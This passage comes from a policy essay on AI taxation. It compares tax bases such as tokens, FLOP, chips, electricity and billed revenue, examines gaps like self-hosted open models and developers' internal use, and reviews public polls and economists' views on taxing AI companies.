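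Their main reply is that a token tax tracks economic value better than a FLOP tax. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and the developer then improves the model so that it produces the same tokens with half the FLOP. The website is worth just as much and replaces just as much human work, but the FLOP tax on it falls by half while the token tax stays the same. They add that token records would let a government set different rates for different models, and they are open to combining the two taxes.

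The example is persuasive if the tax is meant to replace taxes on labor. But a FLOP tax meant to charge for electricity should fall in this case, because the website now takes less power to produce.

Tokens aren't a stable measure of value either. The next version of the model might write a neater website in 500 tokens, or reason for 20,000 tokens before it starts. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax set as a percentage of the price, so if competition made the developer pass on its savings and charge half as much per token, the tax per token would fall by half too.

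### Use that leaves no bill

Three kinds of AI use are especially hard to tax, and no single tax base covers them all: companies running open-weight models on their own machines, AI developers using their own models internally, and computing done in other countries.

| Tax base | Open model on a company's own chips | Developer's internal use | Foreign computing for domestic customers |
|---|---|---|---|
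| Electricity | Only at large sites | Yes | No |
| Chips | Yes, if bought after the tax starts | Yes | No |
| Rented chip-hours | No | Only on rented chips | Only if the tax depends on the customer's location |
| FLOP | Only if the company reports it | Only if the developer reports it | Only if the seller reports it |
| Tokens sold | No | No | Yes |
| Billed revenue | No | No | Yes |

A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own chips buys no tokens and rents no computing, so taxes on those purchases would miss it. Electricity taxes usually would too. Virginia's tax and Salinas's bill both exempt data centers below a threshold of one megawatt, enough to power about 700 AI chips. Irwin and colleagues regard self-hosting as a central weakness of their audit. A chip registry would help find the owners, but it wouldn't show whether they used the chips for AI or for engineering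 simulations.

A customer's incentive to avoid a token tax by running an open model on its own servers depends on its spending and the tax rate. With a 10 percent tax, a law firm that spends $100,000 a year on tokens could save $10,000 by switching, which wouldn't justify buying a $320,000 server with eight chips. A bank that spends $10 million could save $1 million a year, enough to pay several engineers to run an open model. High rates would therefore drive away the largest users first. Casar's bill would still tax some of the users who switched, but only if someone could show that they had used the model to cut workforce costs.

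Developers' internal use is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to slow AI. A developer can use its best model to write code, generate training data and run experiments for the next one without selling any tokens. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, a model made 100 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or a trillion tokens. If those tokens had a market price of $10 per million, a 2 percent tax on their value would be $200,000. If officials instead valued them at their production cost, at 27 cents for each dollar of sales, the tax would be $54,000. A model that the developer hasn't released has no market price to calculate either figure from.

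A tax on tokens that companies buy could also encourage them to develop AI in-house. Faivre and Cen suggest pairing the token tax with an excise tax on data centers, which would cover training and internal use. They also think few companies outside the AI industry would build their own models to avoid a low tax, because of the expense. But downloading an open model costs much less than building one, so their argument applies better to training than to self-hosting.

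Computing abroad is a problem mainly for taxes on chips, electricity and chip-hours, because a tax based on the customer's location, like Chicago's, applies wherever the servers are. Irwin and colleagues consider this a major advantage of token taxes, since countries without their own AI companies could also collect revenue. Many countries already make foreign sellers of digital services charge tax at checkout.

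It's less clear that cloud providers could collect the tax in these cases. A Canadian cloud provider may have no legal duty to the US government, and it doesn't necessarily know where the developer's customers are. The developer or the application company has the customers' billing addresses.

A developer could also train a model abroad and bring home only the finished parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

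### Taxing the bill instead

A tax on billed revenue avoids most of the measurement problems, because the tax owed doesn't depend on how a developer divides text into tokens, and outside auditors already check companies' accounts. If a developer charges customers for reasoning tokens that its model never generated, the tax applies to the overcharge too.

Records of computing would still be useful as a rough check on reported sales. If a developer spent $27 million on chip time to serve customers, typical profit margins would imply about $100 million in sales. If it reported only $40 million, auditors would have a reason to ask about the $60 million difference. The developer might have a good explanation, such as a large free service or unusually low prices. This check needs only the cloud provider's invoices, which makes it much easier than the token audits that Irwin and colleagues propose.

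An AI tax applies only to revenue from AI, but companies often sell AI together with other products. Suppose an office software package costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant. If the assistant accounts for $10 of the price, a 10 percent tax is $1. The seller could reduce the tax to 10 cents by pricing the assistant at $1 and the rest at $29. Many US states tax the whole price of similar bundles unless the seller's records can separate the taxable part. Under that rule the tax might be $3, with $2 of it falling on other software such as spreadsheets and email.

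Free services are harder to tax on revenue. If a free chatbot earns money from advertising, the law could count that revenue, but the chatbot may earn nothing and serve only to attract future subscribers. A search engine that answers questions with AI also earns advertising revenue, but much of it would exist without the AI. The other base in Casar's bill, the market value of tokens, might cover free use, but it would bring back the problem of counting tokens.

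Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation would extend value-added taxes to digital services they don't yet cover instead of creating a separate AI tax, Bloomberg Government reports. The office software company would then owe the same rate on the whole $30, and nobody would have to decide how much of it was for AI. This is simpler to collect than any tax on tokens or FLOP, but it can't make AI more expensive relative to other digital services, so it would suit a government that wants to raise revenue rather than slow AI.

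## What economists and voters say in surveys

Pollsters usually describe an AI tax in a sentence, and most voters support it without having to consider how the government would count tokens or who would end up paying. Their support helps a legislator judge whether a tax could pass, but it isn't evidence that the tax would protect jobs or make AI safer.

### Polls on taxing AI companies

Ramzanali cites several polls to show that majorities support new taxes on AI. Impact Research, a Democratic polling firm, and others conducted one for Project 270 in October 2026, covering registered voters in presidential battleground states. Another, from June, was for Working Families Power, which works with the progressive Working Families Party. According to The New Republic, it surveyed 2,511 working-class registered voters, with extra interviews in swing districts. It defined "working-class" by income,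 education, type of work, homeownership and financial security.

In July, the progressive think tank Data for Progress tested a tax on AI companies with four different uses for the money.

All three sponsors are on the left and have a reason to publicize results that favor a tax. Verasight, a commercial polling company with no obvious stake in the question, paid for its own survey of 1,000 adults from June 3 to 8, described in its *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). The same month, it asked 1,690 adults about Sanders's proposal to make AI companies hand over half their stock, according to TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*.

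| Proposal | Support | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| New taxes on AI and big technology companies | 64% | Project 270 |
| Tax on large corporations that replace workers with AI, to pay for a worker unemployment fund | 69% | Working Families Power |
| Tax on AI companies to pay for job training | 74% | Data for Progress |
| Tax on AI companies to create jobs | 74% | Data for Progress |
| Tax on AI companies to expand unemployment insurance | 70% | Data for Progress |
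| Tax on AI companies to pay for a universal basic income | 59% | Data for Progress |
| Tax on AI companies and data centers to pay all Americans a dividend, as one of seven boxes to tick | 39.9% | Verasight |
| Transfer of 50% of AI companies' stock to a public fund | 69% | TNW, on Verasight's poll |

These percentages are for different taxes. Project 270's result covers AI and big technology companies together, so a voter angry at Facebook could say yes without having a view on AI. The tax in the Working Families Power poll is closer to Gates's robot tax than to Casar's bill, because employers would owe it only if they replaced people. A law firm that gave every lawyer a chatbot and kept all its staff would pay nothing.

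Verasight's figure is much lower, at 39.9 percent, probably mostly because of the survey's format. Respondents saw a list of seven requests that people might make of policymakers and could tick as many as they liked. The percentages add up to about 200, so the average person ticked about two. Someone who would support the tax if asked about it separately could easily have left it unticked because two other requests mattered more to them. The figure is therefore closer to the share of people who see the tax as a priority than to the share who would accept it.

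The tax still came first on that list, ahead of free retraining at 37.3 percent, easier access to unemployment benefits at 36.3 percent and ending data center tax breaks at 35.9 percent. With 1,000 respondents, gaps that small could be due to chance. Only 8.7 percent ticked "do nothing".

### What the money would pay for

In the Data for Progress poll, the same tax did 15 points better when it paid for training than when it paid for a universal basic income. Casar's choice of a jobs program over a basic income therefore looks politically wise, whether or not it is the better policy.

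But cash isn't always unpopular. A dividend topped Verasight's list, and a cash payment from a tax on AI profits was the first choice of nearly every group in Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*. (Just Capital is a nonprofit that polls people on how companies should behave.) Perhaps people think of "basic income" as a replacement for work and a "dividend" as a share of someone else's profits. This is only a guess, because the polls also differ in other ways.

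In Just Capital's poll, 65 percent of respondents said everyone should benefit financially from the wealth AI companies generate, with 75 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans agreeing. That figure doesn't measure support for a tax. The youngest respondents were less interested in cash and leaned toward public ownership, worker retraining and investment in AI safety. Just Capital's is the only one of these polls with a reported result on safety spending, and no percentage is given for it. None of the polls has a reported result for a tax whose revenue would go into the general budget, as Virginia's does.

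People also like benefits more when the question doesn't mention a tax. In the Working Families Power poll, 84 percent supported free training for workers displaced by AI, while 69 percent supported unemployment benefits funded by a tax, even though corporations would pay it. The New Republic reports that a pause on building data centers had less support, at 60 percent, although Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* calls the tax the least popular idea in the poll.

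### Support after hearing the other side

A Blue Rose Research survey of 56,000 people comes closer to the conditions of a real campaign. Respondents read very short arguments for and against each policy, then had to support or oppose it, with no "undecided" option. The sponsor, the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), has its own proposals for taxing AI wealth. Its report, *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), says 61 of the 79 policies still had more support than opposition after the arguments. The top 12 led by at least 40 points, or at least 70 percent to 30.

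Policies on jobs and training polled significantly better than those on taxes. CSAIP notes that taxes and public ownership are less familiar ways of dealing with AI. It also found strong support for progressive taxes that pay for training, apprenticeships and care work, so voters may be more likely to support a tax when they can see what it pays for.

The totals suggest that AI-specific policies were less popular than general ones. Of the 48 policies that mention AI, 31 had majority support. If the 61 successful policies include those 31, then 30 of the 31 policies that don't mention AI also had a majority. This doesn't show that the word "AI" puts people off, because the general policies may have been popular for years, while many voters were hearing about the AI policies for the first time.

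CSAIP says it doesn't simply endorse whatever polls best, because "a popular policy is not the same as an effective policy".

The biggest omission from the published results is cost, since none covers a token tax or any tax that respondents were told would raise prices. People asked about taxing AI companies probably assume the companies would pay, but Amazon and Google raised their charges by the full rate of Britain's digital services tax. If AI developers did the same with Weinberg's 10 percent tax, a $20 subscription would cost $22. A pollster could measure how much support depends on somebody else paying by giving that price to only half the sample.

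### Half of every AI company

Sanders's plan is much more drastic than a 3 percent tax, yet Verasight found about as much support for it as Working Families Power found for taxing employers. Support fell five points, to 64 percent, when the question named Sanders as the plan's backer, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026). If Verasight gave each version of the question to half of its sample, chance alone would often produce a difference almost that large.

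Voters may answer differently if public ownership is described differently. Opinion Today (2026), a newsletter about polling, lists a July CNBC poll under a headline saying that voters are wary of government ownership in companies. The Trump administration was then buying stakes in companies, so some voters may have been judging Trump. "Government ownership" also sounds less appealing than a "public fund", although the commission in Sanders's bill would hold the shares and cast the votes under either name. According to TNW, redistribution tends to poll better in the abstract than in detail. Support might well be below 69 percent if the question mentioned that companies would owe free shares every time they raised money.

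### Data centers

Some questions give respondents only one side of the argument. *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025) surveyed 1,016 voters in December for Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against big technology companies. It first told them that data centers raise home energy bills, pollute, and take billions from taxpayers while creating few jobs, then asked about a law to make "Big Tech, not taxpayers" pay the true cost. Almost anyone who believed the introduction would say yes. Their answer wouldn't show which policy they support, because the law could be a tax, the end of a tax break, or higher charges for using the grid, like those Virginia's regulators ordered.

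An earlier poll, Tech Oversight Project's *Overwhelming Majority of Surveyed Voters Want Politicians to Do More* (2025), found that voters in Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin opposed new state tax breaks for data centers. Like Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a voter can oppose a new subsidy without wanting a special tax.

Many people doubt that they gain anything from the taxes data centers already pay. In research published by the advocacy group Climate Power (2026), only 16 percent chose the statement that data centers bring in massive tax revenue that pays for local schools and roads and lowers residents' tax bills. The share was similar among Trump voters (18 percent) and Harris voters (14 percent). The statement may well be true in Loudoun County, Virginia, which expects $1.3 billion from these taxes, or about $3,000 per resident, but few places have nearly as many data centers.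 A legislator who promises to spend the revenue from a new tax locally will probably have to show people where the money goes.

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the most careful of these surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel between June 16 and July 19. The survey had no questions about taxes, but it found that 61 percent opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in February and March. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 69 percent of Democrats were opposed.

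Most respondents took part both times, so the increase isn't due to a different sample. But individual opinions are far from settled, since the correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.55, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Most people have probably thought less about taxing data centers, so their views on that could be at least as changeable.

People who oppose data centers don't necessarily support taxing them. Some might welcome a tax as a deterrent, while others might see it as a way for companies to buy permission to build. Virginia's tax would be a weak deterrent, because it adds less than 1 percent to the cost of running an AI chip.

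### Taxing AI to slow it down

In his op-ed for The American Prospect, Casar said that he wanted an AI tax "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program". These polls cover the jobs program, but none appears to measure support for a tax meant to slow AI.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of voters think AI is moving too fast. In the Annenberg survey, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 58 percent of Republicans. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 57 percent said the world was moving too fast for them to keep up. That question was about the world in general, so it doesn't measure support for slowing AI.

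Fewer people want to stop AI altogether. The consumer group Public Citizen titled a September 2026 collection of polls "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately", but Ramzanali says the polls show support for regulation, worry about jobs and opposition to data centers. In Verasight's survey, 17.7 percent selected a ban on using AI. Fortune (2026) reports that workers in a Harris poll didn't want to stop the technology.

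People who want AI to slow down could prefer a rule to a tax. A tax lets the richest developers pay and carry on, which might annoy the voters who most want a slowdown. A pollster could test this by describing the same tax to everyone, but telling half that it would slow AI and half that it would pay for retraining workers. Comparing both answers with support for a legal limit on large training runs would show whether voters want a tax to slow AI or just want the government to do something.

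### Economists' opinions

Nobody appears to have surveyed economists about taxing AI, computing power or robots. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago is well placed to do so, because it regularly asks panels of prominent economists whether they agree with policy statements and how confident they are. In 2017, most of its panel agreed that robots and AI would bring gains large enough to compensate the workers they harmed, but the center didn't ask how a government should collect the money.

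Without a survey, this section can report only the opinions of individual economists. Of four who often appear in this debate, Simon Johnson is the most favorable to a compute tax, which he has called a sensible way to slow automation. Like Daron Acemoglu, he thinks the tax system favors machines over workers, according to Fortune.

Erik Brynjolfsson agrees that the tax code is biased, but he suggested to the Wall Street Journal that fixing the bias could work better than a new tax on computing, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Pascual Restrepo, who wrote about the bias with Acemoglu, opposes a compute tax because it would also fall on useful applications.

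Anton Korinek told the Journal that the compute tax had become "much more mainstream" within three months. He was describing how many people were discussing the tax, not endorsing it. Korinek and Lockwood would generally wait until the AGI stage to tax computing itself.

Johnson, Brynjolfsson and Restrepo agree on much of the problem but disagree about the remedy. Michel, at Cato, disputes both the problem and the remedy. These economists are not a representative sample of the profession, since journalists mostly call economists who already work on automation or have a strong view of it. Most tax specialists have not publicly stated a view.

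Some of the disagreement is about the future of AI rather than taxes. Andrew Lautz, director of tax policy at the Bipartisan Policy Center, told Roll Call that the progressive proposals make sense for someone who believes AI is the broadest technological disruption since the World Wide Web, but that nobody knows yet whether it will be. Muresianu said in the same article that the worst predictions about jobs hadn't come true, and that he would choose reforms that are sound either way. An economist could consistently oppose a token tax when unemployment is 5 percent and support it when unemployment is 15 percent, so a useful survey would have to cover both cases.
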